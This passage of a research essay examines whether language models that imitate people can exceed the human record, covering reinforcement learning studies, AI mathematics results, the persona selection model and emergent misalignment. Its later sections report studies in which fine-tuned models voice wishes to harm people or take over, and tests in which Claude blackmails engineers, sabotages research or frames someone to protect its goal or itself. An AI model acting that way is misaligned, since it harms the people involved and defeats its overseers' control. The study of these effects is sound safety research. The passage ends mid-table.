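For the same reason, the imitator avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Their pharmacist had seen kidney results that the transcripts left out. Here the expert learns everything from experiments that the record shows in full, so the imitator never has to treat its own choices as evidence of facts it hasn't seen. Lampinen and colleagues agree that an imitator would still have trouble if the demonstrator knew more than the record showed.

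The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over whether imitators of learning algorithms only recognise tasks from training. No training game had a link from D to E, so the imitator could not have recognised a game with that link from training. It may have learned a more general procedure for interpreting experimental results, at least for five variables.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In their game, the player earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, and a hidden rule sets which of the three counts. In each of three trials, the player can change one feature of an object, choose that object, and see whether this earns a reward. The player then has to choose between three objects that are each unique in a different way.

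In 2023, Chinchilla could use this strategy, but it needed a good deal of help. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rule concerned only two of the three features. The model could then play games in which the rule concerned the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The examples also had to test the features in the same order every time. The researchers tried ten sets of examples for each test and kept the set that worked best on the two familiar features.

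Explanations also strongly affected what smaller imitators learned. In one set of training games, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the imitators could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some imitators to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others to predict ones that mentioned texture. When a later game separated the features, each imitator mostly followed the feature mentioned in its explanations. The human record is full of such explanations, which may help a language model learn why people did something as well as what they did.

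A pharmacy model might use this strategy to find out why a batch of infusion bags keeps turning cloudy. If its transcripts show pharmacists changing the diluent, then the temperature, then the order of mixing, it could propose the same series of tests for a fault that nobody had recorded, and the results could identify a cause that none of those pharmacists knew.

But the games are much simpler than real science. They have only a few variables, no feedback loops, and a short list of possible experiments. Most importantly, the player already has the right variables and only needs to find the links between them, whereas a chemist with an unexplained result may have to invent the variable first. An imitator's discoveries also stay in its context, so Byrnes's doubts about frozen models still apply.

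### Predicting people in unfamiliar experiments

In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator depends on its prediction of what people would do. Psychology experiments are a good way to check such predictions, because researchers can put people in the same situation and compare what they do with what was predicted.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They collected records of 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary language. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on these descriptions. The training penalised only errors in predicting the participants' choices.

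They tested it on participants it had not seen, and on experiments that differed more and more from those in its training data. In one familiar experiment, participants fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and a new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment offered three options where a familiar one had two, and another tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty per choice, so lower is better. Psychologists had built each of the specialised models for a particular kind of experiment.

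| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A penalty of 0.44 means a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person actually made, and a penalty of 0.58 means 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did well in six other new kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

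These results are good evidence that imitation can carry over to new mixtures of familiar elements, but weaker evidence that it can carry over to less familiar situations. The training data had experiments with two options and with more than three, so an experiment with three falls between them. The fine-tuning data had no logical reasoning, but Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which very likely included many logic puzzles. The gain on logical reasoning was also modest, from a typical probability of about 15% to about 19%.

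Critics have asked how Centaur makes its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that it still did much better than the specialised models after crucial information was removed from the instructions. In four experiments, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions entirely or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models did in all four. When they left only the participants' sequence of key presses, it still did better in two.

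Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand instructions. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the transcripts still showed what each participant had done so far. If someone keeps pressing other keys, a good predictor should predict that they will keep ignoring the order. The sequences of bare key presses are stronger evidence, because they show that part of Centaur's success comes from using people's habits, such as how often they switch keys. But Centaur did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it makes some use of the instructions and descriptions.

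Relying on such habits matters much more when a model acts on its own predictions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A person might play the first machine for 55 rounds, notice the change, and play the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of this person's last 99 choices correctly, but a player who followed it would never switch machines.

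Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, adding its own choices to its context instead of a person's. Centaur adapted only weakly when the machines changed, and in some runs it kept playing the bad machine to the end. Llama without the extra training came closer to the expected behaviour but was worse at predicting each choice. The researchers compared both with a standard mathematical model of learning because they had no human data for this exact version of the game.

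They also used a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was worse than a specialised model at predicting people's choices. When it took the test itself, it made far more mistakes than people do, both by continuing to use an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

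Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices, with better results. In a task where participants choose between exploring and collecting rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues studied the same task and found that Centaur did not change its behaviour as people do when they have more rounds left to play. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

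Like the driving model that braked only when its brake light was on, the model predicted well but did not choose well once it acted for itself. Pharmacists mostly do what they did yesterday, so a pharmacy model could score very well on their transcripts and still be slow to detect a new shortage.

Centaur also sometimes does better than people when it should do as badly as they do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports that it recalled too many digits and gave superhumanly fast reaction times. A model with a list of digits in its context can read them back, so to imitate a person it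 has to predict what that person would forget. Centaur does badly at this task, which is the same one Yudkowsky's actress faces.

Centaur does copy some human weaknesses. In one experiment, participants predicted the choices of either other people or an artificial player in an economic game. They were much less accurate at predicting the artificial player. Centaur was too, with 64% accuracy for people and 35% for the artificial player.

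Others object to what Binz and colleagues concluded about the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a model that predicts people's choices must work as their minds do. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction. It matters less to a hospital than to a psychologist, who wants to explain the mind.

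### Models that stop at a past date

None of these experiments tests whether an imitator can produce a concept that nobody in the record had. One way to test this would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date, then see whether it can reach an idea that people had later. Several groups have built such models, mainly to study history, and their tests show how hard it is to keep later text out of the training data.

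A researcher first has to make sure that no text from after the model's cut-off date has leaked into the training data, for example through a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that stops in 1913 should be worse at predicting descriptions of later events and unable to answer questions about them, so a correct answer would be a sign of leakage. For the historical models, the descriptions did begin to get harder to predict around the cut-off dates.

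Such signs can be ambiguous. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840. The paper compares how well this model and modern models predict the text about each year in histories that scholars compiled after 1840. Relative to the modern models, its predictions got worse for the later years, but so did those of other models of old text whose training did not stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

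These checks establish what a model does not know. A fair test of whether it can reach a later idea would also need a model about as capable as an educated person of its time. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports on GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. The model was free of later ideas, but its writing was less fluent and cogent than real writing from the period. The paper leaves open whether historical models can reason as well as models trained on the much larger supply of modern text.

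Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. To test whether a model could make the same discovery, a researcher could take one whose training text ends in 1913, describe the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and ask for a theory of gravity that explains it. If the model failed, this might only mean that it had too little training text to do physics at all. The researcher could check this by first asking for results that ordinary physicists of 1913 could derive. If the model produced the theory, the researcher would have to rule out both leakage of later text into the training data and help from the prompt. Few people in 1913 knew that Mercury's orbit was the right place to look, so a prompt that mentions it gives away part of the discovery.

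Byrnes's proposal to remove only linear algebra would avoid the problem of a weak model, because the model could still learn from everything else in the modern record. But the researcher would have to find every trace of linear algebra in trillions of tokens, including in physics, statistics and computer code, where it often appears under other names. Filtering by date is much simpler, but it leaves far less text to train on.

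## How much of today's ability comes from imitation

The chess models and the small causal experimenter of the last section learned by imitation alone, but developers trained the chatbots and agents that people used in late 2026 with large amounts of reinforcement learning after the imitation. Cohen and Hutter's case for safety doesn't cover such systems, and how much that matters depends on what the reinforcement learning contributes. If it mainly makes a model choose more reliably among things its base model might have done anyway, a developer could get most of the same ability from an imitator, and the case would cover much of what today's systems can do. If it supplies plans and ideas that the base model would never produce, the case covers only the less impressive part of what they can do. Conduct is a separate question, because reinforcement learning could change how a model behaves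 even if it adds little ability.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes credits 99% of a language model's skilful behaviour to imitation and 1% to post-training. His partly made-up example is a hard proof that a network with random weights would write with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pre-training supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. But those 156 bits include learning to write English and mathematical notation at all. A mathematician who wants the proof will care more about the last 8 bits, which raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 30%.

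Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes the weights much less than pre-training does, because most of its computation goes to generating attempts. He adds that this might change as developers do more reinforcement learning, and that people should then worry more about deception. In a February 2026 footnote, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* still attributed ability "almost entirely" to pre-training, citing three papers from 2025. A reader objected that reinforcement learning had taken a growing share of training since then, so older papers might not stay relevant for long.

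### Giving a model many attempts

One way to look for hidden ability is to let a model try the same problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that is right 2% of the time seems useless if judged on one attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate per attempt to 80%, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do.

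*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare base models with versions of them trained further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it tests Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to competitions. The main training runs rewarded only correct final answers. As expected, the trained models did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every set. On a set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead on competition problems, but its base model eventually passed it too.

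Training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve while raising its average score. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises this chance to 80% on four fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rises from 2% to 64%, but the share solved within 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 80%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training, as single-attempt scores rose and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

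Mathematics problems have short answers, so a model with many attempts might guess some of them. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 hard arithmetic problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. On a harder competition set, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes every test by luck. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had selected it from reasoning the base models could already produce.

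Distillation, by contrast, trained a student model to imitate a stronger teacher's worked answers, and the student then solved problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. In these experiments, more imitation added new ability while reinforcement learning mostly did not, although the teacher may have gained its own skill through reinforcement learning.

### Getting more from a base model without training it

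If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, a program should be able to do much the same to a base model without further training. Lowering the temperature adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, so that the most likely answers gain the most.

Suppose a model can open a proof in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60%, split equally among three continuations, so each of those complete proofs has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.16 and 0.36, and picks the first opening 31% of the time. If it squares the probabilities of the complete proofs instead, the first opening gets 0.16 and the second gets 3 ×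 0.2², or 0.12. The model then picks the first opening 57% of the time, although that opening was originally less likely. Karan and Du think squaring the probabilities of complete proofs suits reasoning because an early wrong step can look promising and still lead only to weak continuations.

No program can list every possible answer, so the researchers' program revises a draft. It writes a passage, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It repeats this many times before moving on to the next passage. The method uses no reward or answer checker, but it needs much more computing for each answer.

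Karan and Du tried this on two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and a smaller Phi model, and compared it with a standard form of reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems similar to those used in the reinforcement learning, their method nearly matched the trained model. On programming problems and general requests, which that training did not cover, their method often did better. Its answers also stayed varied, so it kept its advantage over the trained model when both had several attempts.

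Venhoff and colleagues (2025), the third paper Byrnes cites, found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to reasoning moves such as checking a step, and switched these on in base models at suitable moments. On two sets of mathematics problems, this closed up to 91% of the gap between base models and models trained to reason, while steering only 12% of tokens and leaving the weights unchanged. They conclude that base models can already reason and that further training teaches them when to do it. But recognizing when to reason is also an ability. A pharmacist who can check a dose but never thinks to do so will not catch errors.

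### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which base models already know well. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including coding, science and logic puzzles. Its average single-attempt score rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, the range hardly grew or even shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

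*ProRL* started with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which owed much of its reasoning to reinforcement learning. The paper is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but we can learn little from it about how much ability imitation of people had produced on its own.

In a more controlled test, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including chains of more than two. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this skill. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

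These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Where the human record is full of worked examples, as in school and competition mathematics, reinforcement learning seems mostly to select from what the base model has learned. On invented puzzles that hardly anyone has written about, there is little to select from, and reinforcement learning can build up a skill the base model did not have. Byrnes expects roughly this division in his July essay. The 99% share therefore depends on the task, and also on how long developers train the model, so it cannot be a fixed property of language models.

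### What success in many attempts leaves open

With enough attempts, a program that typed random tokens would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a practical number for a laboratory. The reply works for the problems they tested, but it also means that whether "the base model can do it" always depends on how many attempts someone has chosen to allow.

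Someone or something also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. A program can run tests on 256 pieces of code and keep the one that passes. Hospital staff with 256 proposals for dividing the ifosfamide have no such test, so even if 5 of the proposals are good, the staff are hardly better off than if none were. Reinforcement learning moves the checking into training, so that the model can give one good answer when no checker is available.

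Small gains in dependability can also make an infeasible task feasible. A model that errs on 1% of steps completes a hundred-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, it would do so about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning cut the rate from 10% to 1%, the base model could already do each step when tested on it separately, but only the trained model could run the hospital pharmacy for a month, because the hospital can't keep restarting the month until the model gets through it without a mistake.

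The example also limits what we can conclude about safety. Each of the hundred steps might be one a pharmacist would take, but training selected the whole sequence for its result. A high pass@k shows that the base model sometimes produces a successful answer, but we cannot infer from it whether reinforcement learning favoured honest or dishonest successes.

Finally, the term "base model" now covers more than it used to. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a new base model, describes testing it after a "reasoning stage" in its training. It also notes that Qwen and Nemotron base models from other developers can occasionally solve hard problems without examples. A developer can include step-by-step reasoning in base training, and if an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that reasoning, the new base model learns some of the earlier model's skill.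 A high score would then show that a model can learn the ability by imitation, but not that the ability came from people.

### Demonstrations that experts write to order

Comparing a base model with the finished product can also understate how much ability comes from imitation, because not all post-training is reinforcement learning. Developers pay experts to write out how they would handle tasks in their fields, then train models to predict what the experts wrote. Byrnes counts this commissioned material as part of what language models imitate.

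Developers can commission work to fill gaps in the ordinary record. Pharmacists record what they decided about a shortage, but rarely the options they rejected or the moment they noticed a mistake. A developer could pay ten oncology pharmacists to write all of this down for shortages that have never happened. The record would then cover situations nobody had faced, and some of the recoveries from mistakes that ordinary transcripts lack. It would still be limited to what the experts know, and they would be imagining what they would do. An expert may divide the ifosfamide more fairly at a desk than on a ward with a frightened family waiting.

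Outsiders can't easily judge how much such demonstrations contribute to leading models, because developers keep them private. Even a few examples can have a large effect. When the AliceAI team put worked solutions in a base model's prompt, the quality and length of those solutions changed its scores substantially, and longer ones generally helped on MATH500. A study that credited everything after pre-training to reinforcement learning would wrongly include the effect of demonstrations.

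### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with known solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results by an internal model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 major ones. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the study of which problems are hard for computers.

A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network. Each point gets one colour from a fixed list, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point settles its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. With ten colours, there are only ten starting choices to try. This method fails when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. Subhash Khot conjectured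 in 2002 that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard (as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to tell games where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from games where almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) sums this up as a problem that stays extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

The proof also applies beyond colouring puzzles. It implies that, for a large family of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

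Proofs in this field usually turn one hard problem into another by encoding each colour as a long string of bits. With a good code, a checker can tell whether a string is a proper encoding by reading a few random bits. The "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour, so 20 possible colours require 2²⁰ bits, or about a million. The "short code" records the answers to only some of these questions. In a noise test, the checker compares the answer to one question with the answer to a slightly altered version of it.

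Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, read the AI's paper on the night of its release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is recursive and differs from both the long code and the short code. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. She still suspects that there is a more natural proof based on a known code. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but a day after the release hardly any human understood any of the new proofs.

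People were also working on the same problem. Quanta Magazine reports that rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The model could therefore draw on a large and active literature, even if it did not include the new code.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

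The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent cannot go below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

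OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, which Aaronson describes as using a completely different approach from earlier records. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables takes about 3.1 billion operations at an exponent of 2.373 and 1 billion at 9/4. Three weeks later, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published an explanation of the method and an explicit algorithm, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI followed with a 111-page preprint that gives 9/4 as the exact exponent, which would mean that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as partly machine-checked and notes that, if it holds, it refutes the long-standing conjecture that a computer could multiply two tables almost as fast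 as it could write down their entries.

A model that only repeated the balance of expert opinion would have answered 2. Aaronson gives another example from the October release, a positive answer to a quantum computing question he helped pose in 2007, when most of his colleagues expected a negative one. An imitator can still reach such a result if it has learned how mathematicians test ideas instead of what they believe, just as the imitators in the causal experiments learned how to investigate. So a surprising answer is not in itself a sign that reinforcement learning produced it.

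### What the proofs refute

An expert who knew the existing codes well called the code in the Unique Games proof completely new, and the 9/4 method did not follow the line of work that had led to 2.37. These results make Byrnes's March 2026 view of what language models can do hard to defend. He had cited reports that they fall back on familiar ideas when work is very original, and he doubted that they could form new concepts of their own.

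Byrnes could answer that a new code is still a small step. Codes, noise tests and recursive constructions all existed before, and he has always accepted that models can recombine known ideas. His rough test is that a result hasn't departed from the training data in the way that matters if someone else can read it and understand it at once, whereas nobody can learn linear algebra that way. The Unique Games proof is not easy to read, but some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, and a specialist could explain the matrix method within three weeks. Since a student also needs a few weeks to learn linear algebra, the test doesn't settle whether these results depart from the training data in that way. They do fall far short of his larger example, a civilisation's worth of new sciences, each built on the one before.

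The proofs are more of a challenge to his two claims about imitation taken together, that it supplies almost all of a language model's ability and that it cannot go far beyond the human record. If these discoveries go far beyond that record, at least one of the claims is wrong for the model that made them. If reinforcement learning supplied the new ideas, his either-or still holds, but the model is already on the more dangerous side of it. If imitation supplied them, he has underestimated imitation, and a system covered by the argument for safety could do far more than he thought.

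Public accounts of the model cover how OpenAI used it in more detail than how it learned. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes an "internal frontier model" and reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out a search over millions of separate attempts as the usual explanation, but a model can try and reject many ideas within three hours, and either kind of training could have taught it to do so.

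OpenAI's Noam Brown, who helped to develop its first reasoning models, discussed an earlier proof in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which 10,000 agents had worked on for 88 hours. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* that Brown gave the teamwork at most 10% of the credit and the rest to a very strong general model. This doesn't explain what made the model strong. Brown also noted that mathematical results are easy to check, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. But mathematics also has centuries of textbooks and proofs to imitate, so success in the subject doesn't by itself show how much of the model's ability came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

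OpenAI could get closer to an answer with the method that Yue and colleagues used. It could give the text that led up to the definition of the new code to the model from before reinforcement learning, and measure the probability that model assigns to the definition. A probability of one in a thousand would suggest that reinforcement learning had picked out an idea that imitation already made available, while one in a trillion would suggest that the idea came from reinforcement learning. The comparison would need care, because reinforcement learning may also have shaped the text leading up to the definition, and the base model may have learned from the reasoning of earlier trained models. Outside researchers cannot run this comparison, since *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, lists both proofs as the work of a model that OpenAI had not released.

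## Whether human-like conduct carries over to unfamiliar situations

A model may behave well in a situation its training data never described if it has inferred what kind of person it is imitating. Suppose the pharmacy transcripts never show a pharmacist who could gain by lying to a wholesaler, but do show pharmacists admitting dosing errors and promptly giving doctors bad news. A model could learn these as separate habits, which would give it no guidance when a wholesaler asks how many patients need ifosfamide. Or it could infer that the pharmacists are honest, and predict that an honest person would give the true number.

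The pseudonymous writer Janus popularised this way of thinking in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which govern how things unfold but have no aims, whereas the characters in the model's text have aims that differ from one character to the next. The comparison suits base models, but it doesn't explain how developers get the single character that a chatbot mostly speaks as, or what that character will do in new situations.

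### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the main idea to Janus and others. In pre-training, a model learns to write as a huge range of personas, because it can't predict a novel or a forum argument well without some representation of what each participant wants. Post-training then narrows the range. Marks and colleagues call the character whose side of the conversation the model writes "the Assistant", and they treat every training example as evidence about who that character is. Each example makes the model favour characters who would have replied that way over those who would not.

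Suppose a developer accidentally trains the pharmacy model on a dialogue in which the assistant recommends a dangerously wrong dose. The starting percentages and the chances of a wrong dose in this table are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Kind of character | Before training | Chance of recommending the wrong dose | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
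| Careful | 97% | 1% | 52% | 3% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 27% | 74% |

The examples concern doses, but a malicious character would also lie to wholesalers, so the bad behavior spreads to subjects the examples don't cover. The effects of good examples can spread in the same way. After training, the context continues to shape the character by providing more evidence about it. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do. Even the chatbot's makers can only partly answer that question because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the Assistant's personality depends on countless associations that they did not choose.

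Under the theory, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and a model can also learn skills that no character in the human record had, such as the format for calling Anthropic's tools. Sometimes a model stops acting as the Assistant altogether. For example, when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as if it were part of a computer program.

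Some of the evidence comes from odd results in fine-tuning. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. Another team trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen only descriptions of this behavior and no examples.

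Chatbots also describe themselves in ways that make sense only for a person. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-finished sentence about hiding its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, so the model had probably picked it up from writing about AI.

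Researchers have also looked for these characters in models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" feature, and found that the model behaves worse when it is turned up and better when it is turned down. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. This direction exists in the models before post-training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training. Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may be easier for current tools to interpret than new ones, which would make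 the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is.

Some mistakes are harder to reconcile with the theory, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare these to the mistake of a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so makes a clever character say something silly. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with evidence of incompetence. The theory is more useful for predicting whether a model will be benign, because it implies that the Assistant's intentions will be recognisably human even when its execution is not.

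### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a trait spreading comes from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned chat models on thousands of exchanges in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The models' answers then included wishes to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

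*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models, and that it did not arise when the code was secure or when the exchange presented the insecure code as educational. The educational control is the most informative part of the experiment, because the assistant still wrote insecure code and only the reason changed. A careful teacher and a saboteur would both supply flawed code to someone who asked for it for a class, so supplying it is no evidence of which one is writing. Developers now deliberately apply the same idea in inoculation prompting. They rewrite the training prompt to ask for the bad behaviour, and the behaviour then does much less harm to the model's wider character.

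If fine-tuning worked exactly like the table, thousands of examples would have made the model almost certain that it was playing a villain, and the rate should have been far above 20%. The rate may be lower because the human record also contains people who write terrible code but are otherwise pleasant, and no amount of code can distinguish them from saboteurs. Or fine-tuning may only loosely resemble Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning follows the rule exactly.

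Later studies have reproduced the effect in other models and with other training data. *A Case for Model Persona Research* mentions models that became malicious after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to show one trait in one field and then tested in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. The traits carried over to the new fields, but "evil" did so much more weakly than sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

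*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) examined four models with public weights. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used to get round safety rules, and weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

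Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on human-written documents with related content, which did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The persona theory can partly explain this difference, because a villain's words in a document are evidence about the villain, while the same words in the assistant's turn are evidence about the Assistant. But the researchers could not rule out that the phrasing of machine-written text also matters, which the theory gives no particular reason to expect.

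Researchers also disagree about what the training does to the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, as its subtitle indicates, treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the training both shifts the model towards worse characters and damages its ability to keep characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character fully explains the model's behaviour. These differences matter in unfamiliar situations because one can guess what a consistent villain will do next, but if the model can no longer hold a character steady, its conduct in one situation is a poor guide to its conduct in another.

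### Training on advice and reasons

The clearest evidence that good conduct can carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people. In the tests, a model working as an agent with a goal comes across an unethical way to protect the goal or itself, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging another system's research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it took such an option.

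| Additional training | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
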